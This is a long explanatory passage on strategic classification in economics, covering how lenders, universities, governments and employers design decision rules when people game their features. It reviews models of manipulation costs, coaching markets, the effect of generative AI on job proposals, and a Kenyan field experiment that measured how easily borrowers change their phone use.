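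Seeing only the score gives the lender some of the benefits of commitment. A lender that saw every feature would put more weight on any that the formula had underweighted. With only the score, it can't separate the features, but it can scale the whole score up or down. If the formula underweighted everything, the lender would notice that differences in scores were too small and magnify them. Ball shows that the best linear formula therefore usually underweights some features to discourage gaming and overweights others to keep the score right on average. In a simpler version of the model, where the features' errors are unrelated, the formula most underweights features that are naturally accurate but that agents differ widely in their ability to game.

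In Ball's running example, two features are equally informative about an agent's quality. The table gives the model's solution when the standard deviation of gaming ability is twice as large for the second feature as for the first.

| Arrangement | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features and cannot commit | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
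| Intermediary commits to a score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender commits to a decision rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

Without gaming, both weights would be a third and the error would be 0.333. Gaming therefore adds 0.044 to the error, and even a lender with full power to commit can remove only about 0.002 of that. Most of this increase arises because the lender doesn't know each agent's gaming ability and can't learn it under any of the three arrangements.

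Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that nonlinear rules typically beat linear ones, but they prefer linear rules because these are simpler and easier to verify. Ball constructs a rule that accepts only two exact values of a feature and gives anyone with another value a very bad decision. Everyone has to move to one of the two values, and which one an agent chooses depends partly on where they start, so the choice reveals something about their natural feature. When gaming ability varies enough, this rule beats the best linear one. Ball considers it unrealistic because agents would need perfect control over their features, the decision-maker would have to measure those features without error, and nobody could refuse to take part.

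Ball also warns that keeping the formula secret could make matters worse. If agents have different beliefs about the formula, they will game to different extents, and this adds to the variation that the decision-maker can't subtract.

### Why the best rule may require gaming

Economists can often use the revelation principle to simplify the search for a good mechanism. If a mechanism achieves an outcome when agents misrepresent themselves, another mechanism can achieve the same outcome when they report honestly. The designer works out what each agent would have pretended to be and gives them the result of that pretence when they report honestly. The designer therefore only has to search among mechanisms that give agents no reason to lie.

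This reasoning assumes that pretending costs nothing. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives the smallest example in which it fails. A buyer wants to accept crates of fresh or decent produce and reject rotten ones, but can judge them only by appearance. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. Dye can make decent produce look fresh for 10, and rotten produce look decent for 10 or fresh for 30.

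If the buyer accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, sellers of rotten produce spend 10 on dye to make it look decent, and they make a sale. If the buyer accepts only crates that look fresh, sellers of decent produce spend 10 to make theirs look fresh, and sellers of rotten produce give up because the dye would cost them 30. Every decision is then correct, but only because some sellers dye decent produce.

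When everyone can add 2 points, the pass mark of 7 likewise depends on some qualified agents gaming. The random pass mark between 3.9 and 6.1 prevents all gaming, but it misjudges 5.5% of agents.

Kephart also shows that the principle holds with payments if pretending in two steps never costs less than pretending in one, as is the case for distance-based costs. Without payments, the conditions are much stricter, and ordinary distances don't meet them. A decision-maker who can only accept or reject therefore can't limit the search to rules that nobody would game. The wider search can be hard even when the designer has a complete list of the agents' possible costs. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) shows that deciding whether any mechanism can give each type of agent its intended outcome is NP-complete in general, with or without payments.

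### Menus that reveal hidden costs

A decision-maker who offers several contracts can learn about agents' hidden costs from the contracts they choose. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1986) analyzes a classic case in which a government buys from a firm without knowing how efficient it is.

Suppose a bridge would cost an efficient firm $100 million and an inefficient one $105 million if neither made a special effort to save money. Saving $5 million takes effort that the firm values at $1.25 million, saving $10 million takes effort worth $5 million, and further savings aren't worth the trouble. The government considers the two types equally likely. It can see what the firm spends, but not its type or its effort, and it offers two contracts:

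- a fixed price of $96.25 million;
- reimbursement of up to $100 million in spending, plus a fee of $1.25 million.

The inefficient firm would lose money at the fixed price, so it chooses reimbursement, saves $5 million and breaks even. The efficient firm can take the fixed price, save $10 million and make a profit of $1.25 million. It could make the same profit under the reimbursement contract with no effort, so a slightly higher fixed price is enough to make it choose the fixed-price contract, and each firm's choice then shows whether it is efficient.

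Economists call the efficient firm's profit an information rent. If the government offered a lower fixed price, the firm would pass itself off as inefficient. The government also accepts that the inefficient firm saves only half of what would be worthwhile, because rewarding it for saving more would make its contract more attractive to the efficient firm and so increase the rent. On average, the government pays $98.75 million. It would pay $97.5 million if it knew the firm's type, and $100 million if it offered a single fixed price that both types would accept.

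Kephart and Conitzer show how payments can also help with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an insurer uses a driving test to decide whom to cover, and wants to accept safe drivers and turn away risky ones. Cover is worth 12 to a safe driver and 20 to a risky one. A good result costs safe drivers nothing and risky drivers 15, while a perfect result costs them 10 and 30 respectively. If a good result is enough for cover, risky drivers spend 15 and get insured. Without payments, the insurer therefore has to demand a perfect result, which leaves safe drivers with a net gain of 2. With payments, it can accept a good result and charge 6. Risky drivers would then have to spend 21 for cover worth 20, so they don't apply, and safe drivers gain 6.

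Even payments cannot always attract only safe drivers. Cover is worth 8 more to risky drivers than to safe ones, so if risky drivers' cost of faking each result exceeded safe drivers' cost by less than 8, every offer that attracted safe drivers would attract risky ones too.

A pass-or-fail rule alone has no such menu, because every agent wants to pass and there is no other contract that some would prefer. A lender can add one by varying the interest rate or asking for collateral, but most universities would not sell easier admission. If the decision-maker on the original test could charge successful agents 0.5, half of what a pass is worth, the charge would halve everyone's reach, to 1 point for one group and 0.25 for the other. The best pass marks would then misjudge 3.75% of agents instead of 7.5%. But every qualified agent who passed would have to pay, including those who had no need to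 game.

### When the distribution is unknown too

A decision-maker such as Medicare may not know the distribution of costs either. It then cannot calculate the best rule for its population, but it can still limit its errors.

Suppose the decision-maker on the test knows that some agents can add 2 points and the rest can add 0.5, but not how many are in each group. A pass mark of 6.25 wrongly accepts 7.5% of the first group and wrongly rejects 7.5% of the second, so the overall error rate is 7.5% whatever the mix. If 90% of agents can add 2 points, a decision-maker who knew this could set the mark at 7 and misjudge only 1.5%, so not knowing the mix raises the error rate by 6 percentage points.

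This calculation assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to natural scores. In the worst case, all the unqualified agents near the border can add 2 points and all the qualified ones can add only 0.5. No fixed mark can then keep errors below 15%. The random mark still keeps them at 5.5%, because this result requires only that no agent can add a point at a cost of less than 0.5.

In the linear model, the decision-maker can guess the average gaming ability and bound how far agents are likely to be from that guess. If the natural feature has a variance of 1 and is independent of gaming ability, the expected squared error is $(w-1)^2 + w^4 D$, where $D$ is the average squared distance between agents' gaming ability and the guess. A decision-maker who knows only that $D$ is at most 4 can choose a weight of 0.42, which keeps the error below 0.47, less than half the error without the data. Low weights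 also make a bad guess less harmful. A guess that is wrong by 1 adds 1 to the expected squared error at a weight of 1, but only 0.12 at a weight of 0.59.

Frankel and Kartik's result implies that once a decision-maker's repeated refitting has settled on a weight, reducing that weight slightly will improve accuracy, whatever the distribution. If natural features and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight to commit to is between 79% and 100% of this fixed point, $w$. In that case, the decision-maker can also infer from $w$ that the variance of gaming ability is $(1-w)/w^3$ times that of the natural feature. For example, if refitting settles at 0.5, this ratio is 4 and the best weight to commit to is 0.42.

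Refitting requires the decision-maker to learn agents' true quality afterwards, as a lender does when borrowers repay or default. A decision-maker could also measure gaming ability directly, as researchers did in a field experiment in Kenya. Either way, the estimate helps the decision-maker choose a new weight only if agents' gaming ability stays the same when the weight changes.

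## Costs that change in response to the rule

A correct estimate of manipulation costs can become outdated because the rule based on it can change those costs. If a university gives an admission test more weight, families want more coaching, and the companies that sell it change their prices, hire tutors or develop software. The next applicants then face different costs. Enforcement can also change costs if agents learn from audits what auditors look for.

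On the test with natural scores from 0 to 10, a pass mark of 7 produces no errors when a pass is worth 1 and each added point costs 0.5. Suppose new coaching firms lower that cost to 0.25. Everyone can then add 4 points, so agents with natural scores between 3 and 5, a fifth of all agents, wrongly pass. If tutors instead become scarce and a point costs 1, agents can add only 1 point, and the tenth of agents with natural scores between 5 and 6 wrongly fail. The decision-maker needs to know which way the cost will move, and two recent models differ on this.

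### Sellers who set their prices to suit the rule

Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, treat manipulation costs as market prices. Each feature has one seller, and each applicant has a budget, the most they would pay to be accepted. Applicants whom the rule would reject buy the feature that adds the most to their score for the money. A seller who charges more per point of score than the others sells nothing, so in equilibrium a point costs the same whichever feature it comes from. The price of feature $j$ is then proportional to its weight:

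$$p_j = \rho\, w_j,$$

where $\rho$ is the price per point that brings the sellers the most revenue. If the decision-maker cuts the weight of a feature that is easy to game, its price falls too, and it remains as good a buy as any other.

Raising the pass mark may not help either, because a coach who sells points on the test can cut the price in response. Suppose the coach has no expenses and everyone would pay up to 1 to pass. With a mark of 7 and a price of 0.5 per point, only agents with natural scores between 5 and 7 buy. If the coach cuts the price to 1/7, even an agent with a natural score of 0 can afford to pass, and the coach's revenue rises to 3.5 times what it was. Everyone passes, so half the decisions are wrong. If the decision-maker raises the mark to 9, the coach cuts the price to 1/9 and everyone still passes.

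Sommer and colleagues find much the same in simulations where everyone has the same budget. In most of them, over 95% of the applicants whom the rule would have rejected buy what they need to be accepted. In one example, natural features separate the qualified from the unqualified perfectly, yet no cut-off gets more than 55% of decisions right.

These results depend on the sellers having no production costs. If each point costs the coach 0.25 in tutors' wages, the most profitable price per point is 0.5 at any mark from 2 to 10. At that price, everyone can add 2 points, and a mark of 7 again produces no errors. Coaching software may have almost no production costs, but one-to-one tutoring is closer to the example with wages. Sommer and colleagues also assume that sellers coordinate, because competition between sellers without costs would push prices to zero.

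Accuracy improves when qualified applicants have more money than unqualified ones, since sellers may then earn more by charging prices that only the qualified can afford. In one simulation, qualified applicants have five times the budget of unqualified ones, and the best rule ignores the feature that shows who is qualified and uses an uninformative one instead. This rule, which in effect tests for wealth, is right 96% of the time, compared with 29% for a rule that uses only the informative feature.

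To predict prices, the decision-maker needs to know how much people with different features can pay, so Sommer and colleagues included budgets in the training data. They tested their method on the Adult dataset of census records, using a simulated market and treating capital gains as budgets. When the largest budget was at least 16 times the smallest, their method outperformed a simpler one that treated prices as fixed, but it did worse when budgets were more equal.

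### Planning for next year's costs

In the model by Alhanouti and colleagues, the decision-maker sets a rule in each of two years and knows this year's cost matrix, $\Sigma_0$. Next year's matrix, $\Sigma(\omega)$, depends on a list of numbers $\omega$, one for each feature. In their simulations, the cost of changing a feature next year is this year's cost divided by its number, so a value of 2 halves the cost. The decision-maker knows only that $\omega$ will lie in an uncertainty set that depends on this year's weights $\beta$:

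$$\Omega(\beta) = \{\omega \ge 0 : F\omega \le h + G\beta\}.$$

Here $h$ sets baseline limits, $G$ determines how the weights move those limits, and $F$ links the features' costs to one another. The decision-maker then solves

$$\min_{\beta}\Big(R_{\Sigma_0}(\beta) + \max_{\omega\in\Omega(\beta)}\;\min_{\beta'} R_{\Sigma(\omega)}(\beta')\Big),$$

where $R$ is the average hinge loss after gaming and $\beta'$ is next year's list of weights. The decision-maker learns the new cost before it chooses $\beta'$, so the uncertainty affects only this year's choice. This differs from worst-case design over a fixed set because the first rule helps determine which costs are possible.

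Alhanouti and colleagues' admissions simulation has 10,000 artificial applicants, with SAT scores and numbers of extracurricular activities drawn from American data for 2018 and 2019. A weighted formula, with random errors near the border, determines who is qualified, so the simulation has no data on how students did at college. If admission is worth 1, raising an SAT score by one standard deviation costs 0.87, and raising the number of activities by the same amount, in standard deviations, costs 1.22. Alhanouti and colleagues chose $F$, $h$ and $G$ by hand, so that a feature with more weight can become less costly to game.

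The table compares two decision-makers, using averages per 100 agents. One anticipates how its rule will affect costs, and the other minimises only the first year's loss. In the second year, both adjust their rules to the new costs.

| Simulation | First-year rule | Errors, first year | Errors, second year | Gaming, first year | Gaming, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Anticipates | 26.8 | 7.4 | 37.0 | 2.5 |
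| Admissions | Ignores | 25.9 | 23.7 | 33.8 | 18.3 |
| Artificial data, two features | Anticipates | 25.4 | 5.2 | 25.2 | 1.4 |
| Artificial data, two features | Ignores | 22.8 | 43.9 | 22.8 | 43.7 |
| Admissions plus eight artificial features | Anticipates | 38.3 | 4.4 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| Admissions plus eight artificial features | Ignores | 26.4 | 25.5 | 26.1 | 17.1 |

The anticipating rule makes more errors in the first year and far fewer in the second. It also reduces total gaming, because it keeps the cost of gaming higher next year than this year. But in the admissions simulation, gaming by qualified applicants rises over the two years from 11 to 24 per 100 applicants, while gaming by unqualified ones falls from 41 to 16.

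The size of the second-year improvement is puzzling, because by then the decision-maker knows the cost, which is the same for everyone. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that in this situation a higher cut-off cancels the effect of gaming, however little gaming costs. The best possible second-year rule should therefore make the same number of errors after either first-year rule. The difference between 7 and 24 errors must come from restrictions on the rules or from the method of training them. Lower costs would do more lasting harm if costs differed between agents. For example, if half the agents can add 2 points on the test and half can add 0.5, halving the cost of a point raises these amounts to 4 and 1 and doubles the lowest possible error rate from 7.5% to 15%.

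The uncertainty set's limits on next year's costs also depend on the size of the weights, even though scaling them all equally changes no decision. The rule accepts anyone whose weighted score is at least zero, so dividing every weight by ten gives coaches nothing new to respond to. But with weights of 0.85 on SAT scores and 0.15 on activities, the cost of raising an SAT score could fall to 47% of its current level, while with weights of 0.085 and 0.015 it would have to rise by at least 40%. Alhanouti and colleagues report that both costs always rise under the anticipating rule, which in their uncertainty set requires either very small weights or a negative one. Some of the reduction in gaming may therefore come from shrinking the weights while leaving the rule much the same, which would not reduce gaming at a real university.

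The direction of the effect is also an assumption. In the main simulation, more weight on SAT scores can lower the cost of raising them. In Sommer and colleagues' market, it raises the price of coaching relative to other services. Alhanouti and colleagues also tested a version where more weight raises the cost of gaming, and anticipating the change still reduced total errors over the two years from 67 to 40 per 100 applicants. But the decision-maker knew the direction in both versions, so neither shows what happens when it guesses wrong.

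The model also doesn't solve the original problem of unknown costs, because it assumes that the decision-maker can observe this year's costs. That would be difficult for test preparation, since a university would need to know how much applicants pay for each point they gain. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025) reports that the Princeton Review, a large test-preparation company, charges between $175 and $364 an hour for private SAT tutoring, but that no rigorous study has measured how much such tutoring raises scores.

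### What happened when colleges made tests optional

Alhanouti and colleagues motivate their model by claiming that test-optional admissions reduced demand and prices for test preparation. The evidence for this claim is weak, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

According to Brookings, 55% of colleges on the Common App, a shared application platform, required test scores in 2019–20, but only 5% did in 2021–22. USAFacts' *Are fewer students taking the SAT?* reports that 700,000 fewer students took the SAT in 2021 than in 2020, but the pandemic had also closed test centres. In Marketplace's *The college test prep industry is changing* (2022), the Princeton Review's editor-in-chief said that more students had signed up for test preparation during the pandemic.

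Kaplan, another large company, reported more business when some colleges began to require scores again. One Kaplan executive credited the returning requirements in *During test-optional college admissions, exam-prep companies still thrived* (2024). Another Kaplan executive said in Financial Advisor's *The SAT's Return Has Frantic Parents Hiring $500-an-Hour Tutors* that the main reason was the new digital SAT. These companies have an interest in describing their services as popular, and their statements contain little information about prices. The evidence of a shift to other spending is also indirect. Alhanouti and colleagues cite a story, also published in Higher Ed Dive, which reports that wealthier applicants list more extracurricular activities. That difference could have existed before colleges changed their rules.

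Demand may have held up because test scores still matter when they are optional. Marketplace points out that many scholarships continued to depend on scores, and *Test-Optional College Admissions*, a study of the largest American application platform, finds that elite colleges still received many applications with high scores.

A better study, *The Effect of College Entrance Exam Policies on Test Preparation* (Bell and Kim, 2025), looks at the opposite change, in which states required every high-school student to take an entrance exam. It compares counties in states that introduced this requirement between 2009 and 2019 with counties in states that never did. The requirement increased the number of tutoring centres by 16% on average, and the increase grew from 2% in the year of adoption to 18% four years later. Martial arts schools, which should not have been affected, showed no significant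 increase, and music schools grew by only about 2%. The number of tutoring centres rose by 27% in the richest third of counties, compared with 7% in the poorest third.

This is good evidence that testing policy can create a market for coaching, although the colleges' criteria need not have changed. Bell and Kim count businesses, not spending or prices, so their results don't show whether coaching became cheaper. If the new centres made coaching cheaper or easier to find, they did so mainly where families were already well off. That would have widened the differences in cost that no single pass mark can correct.

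### When tailored applications became cheap

Generative AI provides clearer evidence of a falling manipulation cost, although employers' hiring rules did not cause most of the fall. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for jobs with a short written proposal and a bid, the price they ask. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job posting, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal. Before AI tools were common, a proposal that fitted better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers whose proposals fitted better also put in more effort and were more likely to complete the job.

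After AI tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for proposals that fit the job well fell sharply, and fit no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, better-fitting ones had taken less effort. An employer that still gave workers with well-fitting proposals a $26 advantage would have been paying for a signal that was no longer informative.

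In Galdin and Silbert's simulated market without informative proposals, employers hire the ablest workers less often, and workers bear the loss. Average wages fall by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%, while employers' gains rise by less than 1% because lower wages make up for less able workers. The simulation leaves out any effect of AI on how well people do the job itself.

Other studies differ on how much applicants benefit from AI. Cui and colleagues found that access to the platform's tool made cover letters fit the job better and led to more replies from employers, and that weaker writers' letters improved the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds the largest improvements among weaker applicants, but no increase in interview invitations, because AI mostly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more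 value on high-quality letters written by people. According to Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview about research by Bo Cowgill, AI can hide differences in skill or make them easier to see, depending on who gains most from it.

On the pass-mark test, a tool that gave everyone the same gaming ability would help the decision-maker, who could raise the mark. Such a tool hurts employers who rely on cover letters, because a letter has no underlying natural score. In Galdin and Silbert's model, a good letter is informative because more able workers can write one with less effort. When everyone can produce one with a click, raising the standard doesn't help employers learn who is able.

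### Keeping a rule up to date

A decision-maker that notices a change in costs can adjust its rule but may not recover all the lost accuracy. In the example from Frankel and Kartik's linear model, halving the cost of gaming for everyone doubles the differences in gaming ability. If the decision-maker keeps its old weight and corrects only for the higher average, the expected squared error rises from 0.29 to 0.65. The best new weight reduces the error only to 0.46.

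Some methods that learn from agents' responses can handle costs that change for reasons unrelated to the rule. Dong and colleagues' method, for example, still works if later agents have lower costs than earlier ones. But its guarantee compares the method with the best fixed rule and assumes that agents would have had the same costs under that rule. When the rule affects costs, a method can do well in this comparison and still be much worse than a rule that would have kept the cost of gaming high.

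A decision-maker who learns from responses can also end up repeatedly raising the mark while the coach keeps cutting the price. Suppose the coach with no expenses faces a mark of 7 and sets a price at which everyone can add 7 points. The decision-maker observes this and raises the mark to 12, which would be right if the price stayed the same. The coach then cuts the price until everyone can add 12 points, and everyone passes again.

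How often a decision-maker needs a new estimate depends on how quickly suppliers respond. Tutoring centres took about four years to grow by 18% after states began to require entrance exams, so a university that checked costs every year could probably have kept up. But an employer on Freelancer.com that relied on data from the year before the AI tool would have continued to reward well-fitted letters after they had lost much of their value.

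## A field experiment that measured manipulation costs in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of the research. It also describes a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's approval rule and then took $30,000 from the lender in a day.

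A lender that wants to account for gaming needs to know how easily borrowers can change their calls and texts. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Nairobi by paying people to change theirs, then tested whether the measurements led to better decisions. They first reported the results in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), and have since covered more outcomes and corrected some mistakes. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the August 2026 online appendix hosted by the American Economic Association, documents the design in detail.

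### Why varied rewards reveal the cost

Suppose a person would naturally make $x$ calls a week, and an app pays $\beta$ shillings for each call. Making $d$ extra calls costs the person $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ in money and trouble, so each extra call costs more than the last. The person gains most by making $d = \beta/c$ extra calls, and the app records

$$x' = x + \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

A single reward level can't show both how many calls people would make without a reward and how much the reward changes that number. If people make 24 calls a week at 2 shillings per call, they might naturally make 20 and add 2 for every shilling of reward, or naturally make 22 and add only 1. Measuring calls at a second reward level distinguishes between these explanations.

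| Reward per call | 20 natural calls, strong response | 22 natural calls, weak response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 shillings | 24 calls | 24 calls |
| 4 shillings | 28 calls | 26 calls |

If people make 28 calls at 4 shillings, the natural number is 20 and $c$ is 0.5. Both quantities are now identified.

This works only if the reward changes for reasons unrelated to people's natural behaviour. Suppose people actually respond weakly, but the app raises the reward in December, when everyone makes two more calls anyway. People then make 28 calls, and the decision-maker wrongly concludes that they respond strongly. Random assignment avoids this mistake. In any week, some people get 2 shillings per call and others get 4. With enough people, the two groups would on average make the same number of calls without a reward.

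The calculation also assumes a quadratic cost, which makes the response linear in the reward. A third reward level can test this, since 6 shillings should lead to 32 calls if the assumption holds. Weeks without any reward also help, because they show natural behaviour directly.

Björkegren and colleagues observed most people for several weeks, but many lenders see an applicant only once. To test whether the method would still work, the researchers repeatedly drew one rewarded week per person at random and estimated the costs from those weeks alone. Averaged over the draws, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the originals.

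### The app and the weekly rewards

The participants were 1,557 adults in Nairobi with smartphones. They installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not their content. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants according to what their phone use suggested about them, such as whether they had a high income.

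Each Wednesday the app invited participants to accept a new challenge and showed them the terms only after they agreed. This kept people from declining a challenge based on its reward, though they could still drop out for the week by not uploading their data. The app paid participants by mobile money a week later.

The first 19 weeks measured manipulation costs. In a typical week, about a third of participants received a flat payment, which gave them no reason to change their behaviour. The others received a randomly chosen reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Each behaviour had four positive reward levels, the highest eight times the lowest, and two negative levels that deducted money for each action. Payments were capped at 250 shillings a week at first and later at 1,000.

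People often need time to find the easiest way to game a rule. Björkegren and colleagues tried to speed this up by asking focus groups for the best methods and discussing with each new participant how to change different kinds of behaviour.

### What the rewards revealed

Björkegren and colleagues estimated costs for more than 60 behaviours. The last column of the table shows $1/c$, the number of extra actions a typical person would take in a week if each action earned one cent.

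| Behaviour | Estimated $c$ | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order is plausible because texts are cheaper than calls, and making a call is easier than getting someone else to make one. For behaviours that hardly responded to rewards, such as the average length of a call, the estimated costs are in the millions.

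The individual estimates are imprecise. In a direct comparison, a reward of one cent per text led to 24.5 extra texts a week, with a standard error of 16.1. Björkegren and colleagues show such comparisons for five behaviours, and none of the responses is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level. But a joint test across the rewarded behaviours gives strong evidence that people responded to the rewards overall.

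Rewarding one behaviour can change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to call. The full cost matrix has an entry for each pair of behaviours, but only 5.4% of these cross-effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Björkegren and colleagues therefore set them all to zero and kept one cost per behaviour.

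They also allowed for differences in gaming ability by dividing every cost by a number $\gamma_i$ that is higher for people who find gaming easier. This assumes that someone who is twice as good as average at changing their texts is also twice as good at changing their calls. Part of $\gamma_i$ depends on how people described their technical skills in a survey, and those who described them as advanced found gaming about 9% easier. Björkegren and colleagues inferred the rest from whether each person responded more or less than the model predicted. Overall, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as one at the 10th.

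The unobserved differences in gaming ability matter most for designing a rule, because a decision-maker can correct for gaming that is the same for everyone. They are also the hardest part to measure, because a person who sends many texts in a rewarded week may be good at gaming or may just have had a busy week. Björkegren and colleagues therefore multiplied the estimated differences by a small factor before using them. They chose a factor large enough to make the new rules clearly different from standard ones, then kept it after checking it against several weeks of results, so the spread of gaming ability they used depends partly on their judgement.

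### From costs to a decision rule

In the last eight weeks, the app paid people according to complete decision rules. The ideal payment $y_i$ depended on the person's true characteristics, which the researchers knew from a survey or from phone use in the first week. A standard rule chooses the weights that best predict $y_i$ from natural behaviour. The cost-aware rule chooses them to minimise the average of

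$$\big(y_i - \alpha - \beta^\top (x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed amount, $\beta$ is the list of weights and $C_i$ is person $i$'s cost matrix. The term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ is how far the person will move in response to the weights. This is Frankel and Kartik's calculation of the best weight to commit to, extended to several features and using measured costs.

Both kinds of rule used at most three features so that participants could understand them. The rules for the income challenge, in shillings, were as follows.

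| | Standard rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 301 | 305 |
| For each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| For each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| For each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| For each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

The cost-aware rule reduces the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters but the weight on calls by only 13%, because calls are much harder to change. Given the estimated costs, gaming the standard rule could raise a typical person's payment by about 5 shillings, while gaming the cost-aware rule could raise it by about 1 shilling.

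The researchers randomly assigned each participant a characteristic to imitate, one of the two kinds of rule, and either secrecy or disclosure. Under secrecy, participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, having a high income. Under disclosure, they also saw the formula in words and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. After seeing the formula for a characteristic, participants never received a secret challenge for it.

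Disclosing the formula helped people game it. When they knew the formula, about 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that raised their payment, compared with 39% when they had to guess.

### How much accuracy disclosure cost

The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid and the ideal payment (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics tested.

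| | Standard rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without rewards | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in use, kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule in use, disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Forecast for the disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). When disclosed, the cost-aware rule had an error 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points) and 11% higher than its own error under secrecy. A decision-maker that has to publish its rule could therefore avoid more than half of the added error by accounting for manipulation costs. The $0.51 difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the difference for income alone was only $0.19 and could easily be due to chance.

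Björkegren and colleagues didn't know the manipulation costs when they began, but they measured them well enough to design a better rule. This contradicts Chang and colleagues' general claim that measuring such costs is infeasible, which they made four years after the experiment was first reported. The size of the rule's benefit is less certain.

Björkegren and colleagues preferred characteristics for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that these may be more sensitive to gaming than randomly chosen ones.

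Phone use was also a poor predictor of some of the characteristics. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores, so even without gaming, a rule based on it could reduce the error by less than 2% compared with paying everyone the same. Correcting for gaming can't help much when the data contain so little information. In the 2020 results, which covered three characteristics, most of the benefit came from the third, overall phone activity. With disclosure, the standard rule's error for activity was $5.76 and the cost-aware rule's was $4.01, while the differences for income and intelligence were about $0.20 each. The researchers had defined activity by the calls and texts in each person's first week, so it was unusually easy to predict from phone data.

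Another concern is that many people took part in both stages, so the app had already paid some of them to change the behaviours that later appeared in the rules. When Björkegren and colleagues left them out, the disclosed cost-aware rule still did better than the disclosed standard rule, by $0.57. But in this smaller group the standard rule had a higher error when it was secret than when it was disclosed, so these data do not confirm that disclosure was harmful.

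### How accurate the cost estimates had to be

Using the estimated costs, the model forecast the cost-aware rule's performance well but the standard rule's poorly. People gamed the standard rule much less than the model had predicted, and its error was $4.64 rather than the predicted $7.78. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that measuring costs precisely may not be essential.

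The history of the experiment supports this. Most of the cost-aware rules that participants faced used preliminary cost estimates and a faulty formula for unobserved differences in gaming ability. When the researchers later reassessed these rules under their final model, the median rule achieved 90% of the improvement possible under that model.

Even a rough ranking of costs might be enough. In a simulation based on the measured costs, when the rules were disclosed, the standard income rule had an error of $3.88 and the cost-aware rule had an error of $3.59. A standard rule restricted to the half of behaviours hardest to change had an error of $3.60. For the intelligence challenge, the restriction did not help, but the cost-aware rule hardly improved on the standard one either.

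Björkegren and colleagues also asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. Their answers implied that the cost of changing the number of texts sent was about 100 times the measured cost. A rule based on these answers still achieved about four fifths of the simulated improvement for income, but made no real difference for intelligence. Surveying people is much cheaper than running a field experiment, although nobody has tested the resulting rule on participants.

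### What happens when the costs are wrong

In the 2020 preprint, Björkegren and colleagues simulated the effect of a large mistake about manipulation costs. In the simulation, the decision depends on three features, and the one that matters most is also the easiest to change. Some agents have ten times the gaming ability of the others. The table gives the average squared error after agents respond to each rule.

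| Rule | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3,961 |
| Standard rule, retrained once | 626 |
| Standard rule, retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Standard rule, retrained three times | 4.4 |
| Standard rule, retrained 1,000 times | 1.96 |
| Cost-aware rule with the true costs | 1.94 |
| Cost-aware rule with costs doubled and cross-effects ignored | 10.8 |
| The same rule, retrained once | 4.4 |
| The same rule, retrained twice | 2.5 |

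The standard rule fails so badly because it gives the first feature a weight of about 3. An agent with high gaming ability moves that feature by about 30 units, which adds about 90 points to its score, while an agent with low ability adds about 9. A decision-maker who overestimates manipulation costs by a factor of two still gives the feature a weight of only about 0.66 and avoids most of the damage.

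But an error of 10.8 is slightly worse than a decision-maker would get by ignoring the data and treating everyone the same, because the ideal decisions in this simulation have a variance of about 10. The mistaken rule is more useful as a starting point for retraining. Retraining it once lowers the error to 4.4, which the standard rule reaches only after three retrainings, with two much worse rules along the way.

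Retraining here uses the data from all earlier rounds. Most of the improvement comes quickly, but it takes about a thousand published rules to come close to the best result. If the decision-maker uses only the latest data, the rule never settles and alternates between a high and a low weight on the first feature. The error swings between about 600 and more than 4,000 in the early rounds.

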